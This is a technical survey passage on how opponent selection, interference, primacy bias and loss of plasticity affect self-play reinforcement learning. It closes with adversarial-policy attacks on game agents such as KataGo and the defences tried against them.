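Another reason Vinyals and colleagues favoured hard opponents is that StarCraft contains many cycles. Balduzzi and colleagues split a game into transitive and cyclic parts, which can be calculated from a table of results. Each player's rating is its average result against everyone in the group, counting a draw against itself. The difference between two players' ratings is the transitive part of their result, and the remainder is the cyclic part.

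Suppose A beats B in 85% of games, B beats C in 85%, and C beats A in 55%. The result of a pairing is the share of wins minus the share of losses. The ratings are then 0.2 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C.

| Pairing | Result | Difference in ratings | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| B against C | +0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| C against A | +0.1 | −0.4 | +0.5 |

The remainder is a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player has the same advantage over the next. The ratings alone would predict that A beats C comfortably.

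When a game has a cyclic part, average results depend on who is in the pool. Adding an exact copy of C lowers A's rating to 0.125 and raises B's to 0.175, so B becomes the top player although no one plays differently. In a purely transitive game, extra copies could never change the order. Pools of past versions contain many near-copies, so an agent that maximises its average result may adapt to whichever style has the most copies. It can also ignore a strong counter-strategy that only a few players use. Vinyals and colleagues chose (1 − x)^p partly because it pushes the agent to beat every player instead of doing well on average.

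*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) argues that many games people play, including tic-tac-toe, chess, Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2, have a similar shape. If height stands for skill and width for the amount of cycling among players at that level, the game looks like a spinning top, narrow at both ends and widest in the middle. There are many ways to be a decent player, each of which may beat some and lose to others, but few distinct styles remain near perfect play. The *JiangJun* results for Chinese chess fit this picture, since cycles were most common among versions of middling strength.

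If the claim is right, a pool needs the most variety while the agent is of medium strength. A narrow pool at that stage could leave the agent caught in a cycle, whereas a much stronger agent would have fewer cycles to fall into. Covering all the strategies at the middle level may still be impossible, because the same paper shows that games with many moves can have extremely long cycles. If a game does have this shape, a particular strong agent may still be further from perfect play than its ratings suggest, and Bucci and Pollack showed that an agent can neglect skills even in a game without cycles.

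### Choosing the opponent and the environment together

An opponent's difficulty can depend on the environment. In laser tag, for example, a fast opponent may be dangerous in an open field but easy to trap in a maze. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, a 2023 method that chooses the opponent and the environment as a pair. It is a form of *automatic curriculum*, in which a program selects training tasks to suit the learner's current abilities.

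MAESTRO scores a pairing of opponent and environment by *regret*, the gap between the best result the learner could have achieved and the result it got. It keeps a population of opponents, with a separate store of high-regret environments for each. When it generates a new environment, it estimates the learner's regret against one opponent in that environment and, if the regret is high, adds the environment to that opponent's store. Training then draws on these pairings.

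An invented example shows why the pairing matters.

| Regret | Open field | Maze | Narrow bridge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Opponent 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.37 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.55 | |

A program that chose the opponent and the environment separately, each by its average, would pick opponent 1 on the narrow bridge, where the learner has little to gain. The most useful practice is against opponent 2 on the same bridge. A schedule that seldom offered this pairing could leave the learner weak against opponent 2 on the bridge, even if the learner often met both opponents and all three environments.

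Samvelyan tested MAESTRO in laser tag and car racing, including on human-designed laser-tag levels and Formula 1 tracks that the agents had not trained on. The levels it chose became harder as the learner improved, with more walls in laser tag and more sharp turns in racing. Samvelyan reports that the method made agents progressively more robust and general.

A program can only estimate regret, because the best possible result is unknown. A common estimate compares the learner's latest result with its best result so far in the same environment. If the learner has never done well there, the estimate is low, and the program may treat a hard but winnable pairing as if the learner had nothing left to learn from it. A rule based on this estimate gives the learner too little practice in situations where it has always failed.

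*Learnability* does not require an estimate of the best possible result. It scores an environment by p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts in which the agent succeeds. This is AlphaStar's x(1 − x) formula applied to environments instead of opponents, and it likewise gives low scores when the agent almost always succeeds or almost always fails. An environment in which the agent succeeds 99 times in 100 gets a very low score, even if the one failure is a serious crash. The rule therefore gives the agent little practice with rare failures, such as those in the last 10% of driving and flying situations, which Song considered hardest to train for.

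### League designs in 2026

Prioritised sampling no longer needs a large computing centre. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports training with it on a single desktop machine in about five and a half hours. In the simulation, three drones with nets pursue a fourth. Each side played half its episodes against the newest opponent and sampled opponents for the rest with weights of (1 − x)².

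In this study x is a score instead of a win rate. Pursuers score close to 1 for a quick catch and close to 0 for a slow one. They score 0 if they crash or if the evader survives, and 1 if the evader crashes. An evader that takes a long time to catch therefore counts as a hard opponent even if it is eventually caught, and the system selects it often. The system seldom selects an evader that keeps crashing. It adds a new version of either side to the pool only after that version has passed a threshold against all the stored opponents. This check can catch forgetting that the sampling rule would miss, although an agent could still score well overall after forgetting how to beat one opponent.

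Pursuers trained this way caught an evader from a newest-only run in 93.3% of 10,000 episodes, although they had not trained with it. The evader's own training partners caught it in only 50.9%. This large gap isn't clear evidence that newest-only training causes overfitting. The newest-only pursuers caught a scripted evader more often, in 69.3% of episodes, than they caught the evader they had trained with, so they may simply have been weaker overall. The researchers add that three-against-one pursuit probably reduces overfitting because it leaves the evader few escape routes.

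The same study has a clearer example of a narrow training distribution. Pursuers trained only against the scripted evader caught it in 65.2% of episodes, almost as often as the newest-only pursuers did. But they caught the evader trained with prioritised sampling in only 3.5% of episodes, compared with 22.5% for the newest-only pursuers. Testing against the scripted evader alone would have hidden most of this difference.

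*Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) describes a league for MicroRTS, a small real-time strategy game similar to StarCraft. The league weights opponents by x(1 − x) for 90% of its choices and gives them equal chances for the other 10%. It estimates x from the last 32 games and adjusts the estimate so that it never reaches 0 or 1. After 32 straight wins, for example, x is 33/34, or about 0.97, so the opponent still has a small chance of being chosen.

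But the pool holds at most eight past versions of the agent. When a ninth arrives, the system usually deletes the one that the agent beats most often. A uniform share can't bring back a deleted opponent, so the agent may stop facing an old style and forget how to beat it. The other opponents are scripted bots and one strong outside agent, which the system never deletes.

Leenders and colleagues trained two agents with the same league rules, scripted bots and amount of experience. One was an ordinary network. The other also learned to carry out commands from a second program, such as orders to build particular units. The table shows their win rates over 100 games against each of three other programs.

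| Opponent | Strength rank | Used in training? | Ordinary agent | Agent with commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISocketAI | 1 | No | 1% | 34% |
| TMA | 2 | Yes | 100% | 95% |
| obiBotKenobi | 4 | No | 55% | 97% |

The ordinary agent won every game against TMA, the winner of a 2024 competition, but only about half its games against obiBotKenobi, which Leenders and colleagues rank as weaker. This is probably because the agent had trained against TMA but not against obiBotKenobi.

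The agent with commands did far better against both held-out opponents, although the rules for choosing its opponents were the same. Leenders and colleagues credit the way it had trained to follow commands. They found that a fixed set of commands worked about as well as changing strategy to suit the opponent. This suggests that the learner is a separate cause of brittleness, but the evidence is limited to one training run per agent and one map. The two agents also practised against somewhat different opponents, because each league contained past versions of its own agent.

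## How early learning can block later learning, from 2019

In the MicroRTS league, two agents trained under the same rules for choosing opponents, but one played far better against unfamiliar programs. From 2019, researchers studied the learner's part in such differences more directly by examining how early learning affects later learning. They found that one skill can improve at another's expense, and that an agent can fit its first experiences so closely that it learns little from later ones. A network can also slowly lose the ability to learn anything new.

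Most of this evidence comes from single-agent tasks such as video games, simulated robots and maths problems. It shows what can go wrong in a neural network, but applying it to agents that learn from opponents is still largely inference.

### Two skills that share a parameter

Schaul and colleagues use the term *ray interference* for a pattern in which an agent learns one skill at a time, with long stalls in between. They worked it out exactly for their tiny task, which has two situations and two actions, with a different correct action in each situation. J₁ and J₂ are the probabilities that the agent acts correctly in the first and second situations.

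The agent has three parameters. θ₁ affects only the first situation and θ₂ only the second, while θ₃ makes the first action more likely in both. Raising θ₃ therefore improves the first skill and damages the second:

J₁ = σ(θ₁ + θ₃) and J₂ = σ(θ₂ − θ₃),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Its slope is J(1 − J), so the gradients, which show how each parameter affects each skill, are

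∇J₁ = J₁(1 − J₁) × (1, 0, 1) and ∇J₂ = J₂(1 − J₂) × (0, 1, −1).

The learner changes its parameters in the direction of the sum of the two gradients. Multiplying ∇J₁ by that sum, entry by entry, and adding the results gives the speed at which the first skill grows:

dJ₁/dt = 2[J₁(1 − J₁)]² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂).

The equation for J₂ is the same with the two skills swapped. The first term is a skill's gain from its own practice, and the second is its loss from the other skill's practice, because the two pull θ₃ in opposite directions.

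Suppose J₁ = 0.3 and J₂ = 0.1. Then J₁(1 − J₁) is 0.21 and J₂(1 − J₂) is 0.09. The first skill grows at 2 × 0.21² − 0.21 × 0.09, or about 0.069 per unit of time. The second changes at 2 × 0.09² − 0.21 × 0.09, or about −0.003, so it gets worse even though the agent practises both skills equally often. A skill gets worse whenever its J(1 − J) is less than half of the other's.

Following the equations forward in small steps gives the rest of the history.

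| Time | First skill | Second skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| 24 | 0.92 | 0.44 |

The second skill loses a third of its value and doesn't return to its starting level until time 16. Between times 8 and 16 the agent's total score hardly rises, which is the plateau. The second skill reaches 50% after about 25 units of time, compared with about 7 without the negative term. The agent eventually masters both skills, but a developer who stopped training at time 16 would have an agent that was excellent in one situation and no better than when it started in the other.

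Separate parameters prevent the decline because they remove the negative term. Supplying the correct answers also prevents it, because supervised learning doesn't depend on rewards, which a trial-and-error learner seldom earns from a skill it lacks. The factor J(1 − J) in each skill's update therefore becomes 1 − J, which gives the weaker skill the larger update. From the same starting point, the first skill grows at about 0.105 and the second at about 0.099, although the two still pull θ₃ in opposite directions.

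Whether an agent hits a plateau also depends on its skills at the start. Schaul and colleagues found that when both skills started low, progress slowed to 0.00001 or less at some point in 20% of runs. Plateaus were more likely when the starting skills were more unequal. The researchers also point out that an agent that chooses at random 10% of the time still gets some training in a skill it lacks completely.

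With eight situations and eight actions, typical runs learned about three skills before the first plateau. After that they usually learned one skill at a time, and the time needed to escape each plateau grew exponentially. Schaul and colleagues suggest two reasons. The last skills to be learned have been getting worse for longest, so they start from a very low level. Each attempt to learn a new skill may also disturb all the agent's existing skills, and the next updates repair those and undo much of the new one.

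Schaul and colleagues list opponents among the things that could take the place of situations, but their experiments did not include any. If the defences in the two-attack model shared parameters in this way, practice against A would worsen the defence against B instead of leaving it unchanged. The researchers also warn that choosing tasks by recent learning progress makes the problem worse. AlphaStar's x(1 − x) rule, which gives an agent few games against opponents that nearly always beat it, may carry a similar risk. However, the researchers note that some agents learn complex tasks without plateaus.

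### Interference within a single game

Schaul and colleagues suspected ray interference in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a series of rooms. Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) tested the idea in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*. Their agent stopped improving at a score of 6,600. They then trained a second agent, called Memento, that began every game at the point where the first had got stuck. The two agents had separate networks, so nothing the second learned could damage the first's play. The second agent reached a maximum score of 14,500.

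The original agent did not get past 6,600 even with longer training or a larger network. Its stored experience already included the part of the game beyond that point, so a failure to explore does not explain the plateau. The second agent did well whether its initial parameters were random or copied from the stuck agent. The stuck network could therefore still learn the later rooms once it no longer had to keep playing the earlier ones.

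Fedus and colleagues repeated the experiment across the standard set of Atari games with an agent called Rainbow. The second agent did better than the original in 75% of the games, with a median improvement of 25%. Training the original for twice as long gave a median improvement of 3.3%, and also doubling the size of its network raised that to 7.4%. When they used the simpler DQN instead of Rainbow, the second agent's median improvement was 17%.

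This experiment could not isolate interference, because the training distribution changed along with the network: the second agent spent all its time on the later part of the game, while the original spent only some of its time there. In a second experiment that measured interference more directly, Fedus and colleagues divided each game into segments by score, trained the network on one segment, and checked its prediction errors in the others. The amount of interference depended heavily on the game. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments increased the errors in all the others. In Pong, where the second agent had made no significant progress, training on one segment generally reduced the errors in the others.

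When an agent stops improving in self-play, a developer could try something similar by training a copy of it only against the opponents it still loses to. If the copy soon beat those opponents but lost to ones it used to beat, interference would be a more likely explanation for the stall than the opponents' difficulty.

### Primacy bias and resets

An agent can also overfit its early experiences in a way that damages the rest of its learning. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) call this tendency the *primacy bias* in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

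Their agents trained repeatedly on past experience stored in a *replay buffer*. Early experience gets used most because it has been in the buffer longest. If an agent keeps everything and samples it evenly, then by step T it has used an item from step s a number of times proportional to ln(T/s). After a million steps, it has used an item from step 1,000 about ten times as often as one from step 500,000.

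In the first experiment, the researchers trained an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run. They let the agent collect 100 data points, updated its network 100,000 times on them, and then resumed normal training. The agent had not recovered after almost a million more steps. No developer would train an agent this way, so the experiment shows how severe the damage can be but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

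The second experiment used a more realistic setting, with nine updates for every step in the environment. The agent performed poorly. Nikishin and colleagues then gave its stored data to a new agent that had the same settings but started from random parameters. The new agent improved quickly and came close to the best possible performance.

The failing agent had therefore collected data that were good enough to learn from, and the problem was the state of its network. More data of the same kind would not have helped much, but a fresh network did. The new agent also collected its own data as it trained, so the old data alone may not have been enough. Timing probably mattered too, because both agents made nine updates per step, but the first started with almost no stored data and the second started with a lot.

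As a remedy based on this result, the researchers periodically gave some or all of the network new random parameters while keeping the replay buffer. They tested these resets on the algorithms SPR, SAC and DrQ. The scores below are averages of the middle half of the results, and the Atari and robot scores use different scales.

| Algorithm | Tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
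| SPR | 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | Simulated robots | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | Simulated robots, seen through images | 569 | 762 |

The gains from resets range from 26% to 34%. SAC's gain is the least certain, because the 95% confidence intervals with and without resets overlap. Resets helped most when the agent made many updates per step, and at 32 updates per step they more than doubled SAC's score. On some tasks, such as a simulated cheetah that already ran well, resets didn't help much. Emptying the replay buffer at each reset made performance much worse, so the agent needed to keep its old experience even though it had learned the wrong things from it.

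DeepMind also reset AlphaStar's exploiters to their starting policy from time to time, though it did so to encourage variety. After a reset, an agent could relearn from a pool of its old opponents, much as it would from a replay buffer.

*A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) reports that older data remained over-represented in training however often the agent was reset. More frequent resets could make this bias worse because they often came with more updates per step. The researchers therefore reduced the weight of old data and made the network larger during training. Agents with these changes showed less primacy bias in what the researchers describe as a small-scale experiment.

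Many self-play systems, including OpenAI Five, use an algorithm called PPO, which discards experience soon after using it. This prevents early games from being reused more often than later ones, as can happen with a replay buffer, but it does not protect the networks from every kind of damage.

### Loss of plasticity

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) studied networks that gradually lose the ability to learn new things. This *loss of plasticity* differs from forgetting, because an agent with this problem might still beat all its old opponents but fail to learn how to beat a new one.

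The researchers trained a network on thousands of small tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of photograph apart, such as cats and houses. The network got worse at learning new tasks, even though they did not get harder. It reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th, it did little better than a simple linear model, and with some settings it did worse.

In another experiment, a network learned 100 classes of image, five at a time, and kept practising the old classes as new ones arrived. It finished 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100. Both had the full set of images by the end, so introducing the classes gradually seems to have caused the difference. Gradual training helped at first, and the disadvantage appeared only after about 40 classes.

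Dohare and colleagues also tested PPO on a simulated ant learning to walk. When they changed the friction of the floor every two million steps, the ant adapted less and less well. Even when the friction stayed the same, its performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Most units in its network had become inactive. A reinforcement learner's data change as its behaviour changes, so its network can lose plasticity even if the environment stays the same.

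A learning opponent changes the agent's data even more than friction does, so self-play agents may also lose plasticity. But a decline during self-play doesn't by itself show that lost plasticity is the cause. In Territory Paint Wars, runs that mixed a random player into training avoided the collapse with no change to the network, which suggests that the choice of opponents mattered more there than lost plasticity.

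Two remedies largely preserved the ant's ability to learn. *L2 regularisation* pushes the network's parameters towards zero, which stops them from growing too large. *Continual backpropagation* gives new random values to a very small share of the least-used units at each step. The ant did best with continual backpropagation and slight L2 regularisation together. Several popular training methods, including dropout and normalisation, made the loss of plasticity worse.

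Researchers disagree about how these problems are related. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) suggests that the primacy bias could result from lost plasticity. Interference seems to be separate from lost plasticity. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), changing the function that determines each unit's response reduced the loss of plasticity in Atari agents but did not stop interference. The Memento experiment also suggests that the two are separate, since a copy of the stuck network could still learn.

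### Easy and hard problems for language models

Starting in 2025, researchers reported similar effects in language models trained by reinforcement learning to solve maths problems. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more likely.

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) explains why hard problems remain unsolved during training. The training method compares each attempt with the average of its group, so if every attempt fails, the problem contributes nothing to the update. With eight attempts per problem, all eight fail 92% of the time when the model's chance of success on each attempt is 1%, but only 6% of the time when it is 30%.

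In one experiment, a model trained either on 256 problems that it had failed in all of 128 attempts, or on those problems mixed with 256 easier ones. With the mixture, it improved faster on the hard problems at first, but then levelled off below what it achieved when trained on the hard problems alone.

Sharing training time with easy problems might explain slower progress, so a smaller experiment with one easy and one hard problem is more informative. An unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard one much more than did a related problem that the model found about equally easy, which suggests interference. It is less clear whether the related problem helped, because Qu and colleagues write in one place that it slightly sped up learning on the hard problem and in another that it slowed learning down.

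One remedy is to give the model the first part of a human-written solution on some attempts. The model then succeeds often enough to learn, and much of what it learns carries over to attempts without the hint. On competition maths problems, this raised the share solved at the first attempt from 48% to as much as 58%.

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes the same imbalance in ordinary training. Models became more accurate on the first attempt but solved a narrower range of problems when given many attempts. The paper attributes the narrowing to problems the models could already solve, which supplied most of the learning signal and lowered performance on others.

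Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use the term primacy bias more broadly in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, counting a model's original training as its early experience. They first trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, and then continued with reinforcement learning. These networks came to solve a narrower range of examples, while networks that started from random parameters did not.

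They then trained a language model on different sets of maths problems. The table shows the share of test problems it solved at least once in 128 attempts.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard problems preserved the model's range much better than training on easy ones or on all of them, but it barely extended that range. The gain on MATH-500 was about one problem out of 500. When Nguyen and colleagues trained for four times as long on the hard problems, the model solved more and more of the problems it previously couldn't, but it lost the ability to solve easier ones and solved fewer problems overall. A developer who trains an agent only against the opponents that beat it may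 face the same trade-off.

*Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) finds that early training on unrelated data harms large models less than small ones. The larger models also had less overlap between the units they used for the early and later material, which fits the idea that storing both in the same units causes part of the harm. But doubling the network's size helped the Atari agents little, so size alone may not be enough to prevent the harm.

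### Does the order of opponents matter?

These studies show that what a network learns first can affect what it learns later, but few of them vary only the order of training. Ponnock and Ho (2026) came closer to doing so in *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros*. They cut the game's first level into six segments and trained agents on the same segments in different arrangements. A run counted as a failure if the agent's final win rate was below 10%.

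| Arrangement | Average win rate | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.7% | 0 of 10 |
| Reversed | 48.5% | 4 of 10 |
| Ten random arrangements | 89.0% | 1 of 50 |

The reversed level was clearly harder to learn. There is weaker evidence that the original arrangement is special, because the best random arrangement had a win rate of 95.2% and at least nine of the ten random arrangements had no failed runs. The agent stored a separate value for each situation, so shared parameters can't explain the difference. A simpler explanation is that an agent never reaches the last segment if it dies in the first. The arrangement therefore changed how much practice the agent got on each segment, which is a difference in content as well as order. Ponnock and Ho found no such effect of arrangement for a neural-network agent.

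Studies of how problem order affects language models have mixed results. In *Ladders of Thought* (2026), a schedule that adapted to the model worked best, an easy-to-hard order beat a random one, and a hard-to-easy order did worst. *Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) found no consistent pattern in when an easy-to-hard order helped supervised training.

Tests that involve opponents are rarer still. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) trained language models on maths by having them compete. Models that moved gradually towards harder opponents scored 0.878, and models with the opposite schedule scored 0.865. But the first schedule ran for two rounds and the second for eight, so the researchers say the scores are not directly comparable.

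Molina-Markham, Robaina and colleagues (2025), in *Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks*, trained agents to protect simulated computer networks from attackers. Agents mastered larger networks when their tasks became harder as they improved than when they received tasks at random. When tasks changed in small steps, without regard to difficulty, agents were unlikely to reach the hardest ones. These results suggest that the schedule matters but don't isolate the effect of order, because the three schedules also gave the agents different mixes of tasks.

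No published experiment seems to give identical learners the same set of opponents, equally often, in different orders. A researcher could run one without much difficulty by saving 100 opponents from a finished training run and having new agents play each of them the same number of times, from weakest to strongest, from strongest to weakest, or in a random order. All the agents should then play a short final phase against the same mixture of opponents, because otherwise an agent might do badly against its earliest opponents only because it had met them longest ago.

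Even then, the agents would not have identical training data, because each agent's moves affect which positions it reaches. To address this, the researcher could follow the second experiment of Nikishin and colleagues and train a fresh network on the weakest agent's stored games. If the fresh network learned to beat the opponents that the original could not, the games had contained enough information to learn how, and the original agent had lost the ability to learn from them.

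## Adversaries trained to find untrained weaknesses, from 2019

A neglected skill stays hidden until an opponent tests it, and stored or scripted opponents may never do so. Starting in 2019, researchers looked for such gaps by training a new opponent solely to beat one finished agent. They call this opponent an *adversarial policy*, or adversary, and they call the agent it attacks the victim.

### Freezing the victim

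*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method for simulated robots. The attacker freezes the victim so that it stops learning, and trains an opponent against it. The frozen victim is in effect part of the environment, so the attacker faces an ordinary single-player learning problem. The adversary needs no access to the victim's parameters. It learns by playing games, with a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or a draw.

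The victims were wrestlers, runners and penalty kickers that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play and released. They had practised against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long.

The clearest result came from a game called You Shall Not Pass, in which a two-legged runner tries to get past a blocker and cross a line. The normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games. The adversary stopped the runner in 86% without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without touching it.

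Gleave and colleagues then hid the adversary from the runner. They replaced the adversary's position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical starting position and changed nothing else.

| Runner | Loses to normal blocker | Loses to adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Cannot see its opponent | 78% | 1% |

Blindness hurt the runner against the normal blocker but almost completely protected it against the adversary. The adversary therefore won because the sight of its body led the runner's network to choose bad movements, not because it got in the runner's way.

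The adversary seems to have found the few unfamiliar positions that disrupt the victim's play, since unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain its success. Opponents that move at random or not at all are also unfamiliar, yet they won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo. They won 30% to 50% in the penalty game, but there even a motionless goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker misses. The adversary produced activity inside the victims' networks that was very unlikely in normal play, but the random opponent produced activity that was nearly as unlikely.

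The attack was less reliable in other games. In sumo a player that falls loses, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One of three victims fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the adversary beat the other two in only 62% and 45%, less often than normal opponents did. It did poorly against four-legged wrestlers. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is easier to confuse when it observes more of its opponent's joints. It observes 24 numbers for the two-legged body and 15 for the four-legged one. A four-legged body is presumably also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what the victim sees.

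### Training the victim against its adversary

Gleave and colleagues tried an obvious defence, training the runner against the adversary for another 20 million steps. One runner faced only the adversary, and another faced the adversary in half its games and the normal blocker in the rest. The adversary's win rate fell to around 10% against both.

The runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. The runner trained against both kept most of its skill, though the normal blocker now stopped it in 57% of games, about nine percentage points more than before.

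Gleave and colleagues then froze the retrained runners and repeated the attack. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner. But they won differently, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Practice against one type of attack had removed the runner's weakness to it but left the runner open to another. Gleave and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging, because the attacker could no longer win just by confusing the runner.

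### KataGo and the ring of stones

These robots were not especially skilled, so a better agent might have had no such weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and the one who controls more of the board wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group, which the opponent captures by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties.

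KataGo learns by self-play. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses both to explore continuations. Each *visit* in the search examines roughly one position. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human with more than 128 visits per move.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass too early. After its last move, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of these games. Wang and colleagues stopped the attack with a hand-written rule that prevented KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result. The rule introduced a new weakness, and another adversary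 learned to exploit it by setting up positions in which any move loses stones and passing is correct.

They then trained an adversary against the patched program. An untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo at full strength and learn little, so training went through 28 stages. The adversary started against an early, weak network and moved to a stronger one each time it won more than half its games. After it reached the final network, they increased KataGo's search step by step to 131,072 visits. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

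This adversary first lets KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones, so that KataGo's stones link up into a ring. It then gradually encloses the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is typically 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before. A person who has played Go for a few months might see the danger and save the ring, for example by capturing the stones inside it.

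The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. Its training took 14% as much computation as KataGo's, and an earlier version trained with 7.6% won 94% of its games against the patched program. Yet the adversary plays Go badly. It lost to an amateur on the research team, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. After more than 2,300 games on a public server, it had a novice's rank.

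This is a rock-paper-scissors cycle at a level of play where the spinning-top picture predicts few such cycles. It can be reconciled with that picture, which concerns cycles among players of similar strength, because the adversary is a weak player with one very effective trick. An agent near the top may have few equals that can beat it and still lose to a much weaker player.

Without further training, the adversary also beat two other strong programs, Leela Zero in 6.1% of 132 games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5% of 142. These rates are low, but a novice would normally never win. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 against a leading KataGo-based program on the same public server. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a head start that should guarantee a professional a win against anyone. Other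 players have since used the ring to beat several other programs.

### Why strong programs rarely see the ring

David Wu, who created KataGo, estimates that large, vulnerable rings arise naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. KataGo had trained on about 57 million self-play games, so at most 57,000 would have contained one, and those rings would have differed in size, position and surroundings.

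Self-play is also unlikely to make them more common. To set the trap, the adversary gives up most of the board, and in one game KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. A copy of KataGo would have no incentive to play this way, because it would also rate the ring as safe and expect no gain. Epstein had found the same fault in programs that train themselves.

Wu also has an explanation for the mistake itself. KataGo's network is *convolutional*, which means that each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. Wu thinks it counts a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This works when the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can keep circulating, so the network counts the same liberties repeatedly and overestimates the group's safety. Because this method is right in more than 99.9% of games, training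 does little to push the network towards a better one.

Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two. The change broke the ring but had almost no effect on the true state of the game, yet KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. This supports the idea that the ring matters, though it doesn't show that double counting is the reason.

### A cheap defence and its limits

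In December 2022 Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions with the ring attack under way. Wu had used hand-picked starting positions before. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a week of training in which about 70% of games started from one famous Go problem that other programs had failed to solve.

The much smaller dose was enough to defeat the original adversary. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's May 2023 network beat that adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games without search. With 32 visits of search, the network won all 50 games that Wang and colleagues played.

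They then trained the adversary further, using about half as much computation again as its original training. It won 47% of 400 games against the new network with 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing a ring, but in a slightly different way.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. The table shows how often adversaries beat each version of KataGo at three levels of search. The last column gives the computation used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it was built from, as a share of the victim's training computation.

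| Defence | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ninth-round adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
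| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained adversary | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Different type of network | Retrained ring attack | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The original attack's share is 10% here instead of 14% because Tseng and colleagues put KataGo's own training cost higher.

The "gift" attack relies on the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, rather than on a ring. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the project, explains that KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then tries to capture back, but superko makes that move illegal. The adversary uses the extra turn to rescue a group that had seemed lost. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same whichever version of the superko rule applies. Superko almost never affects a normal game, so lack of practice may explain this mistake too.

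In February 2024 Wu added positions from both the gift attack and the latest ring attack to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary, which captured larger, more elongated rings and beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training its adversary. In each of nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo.

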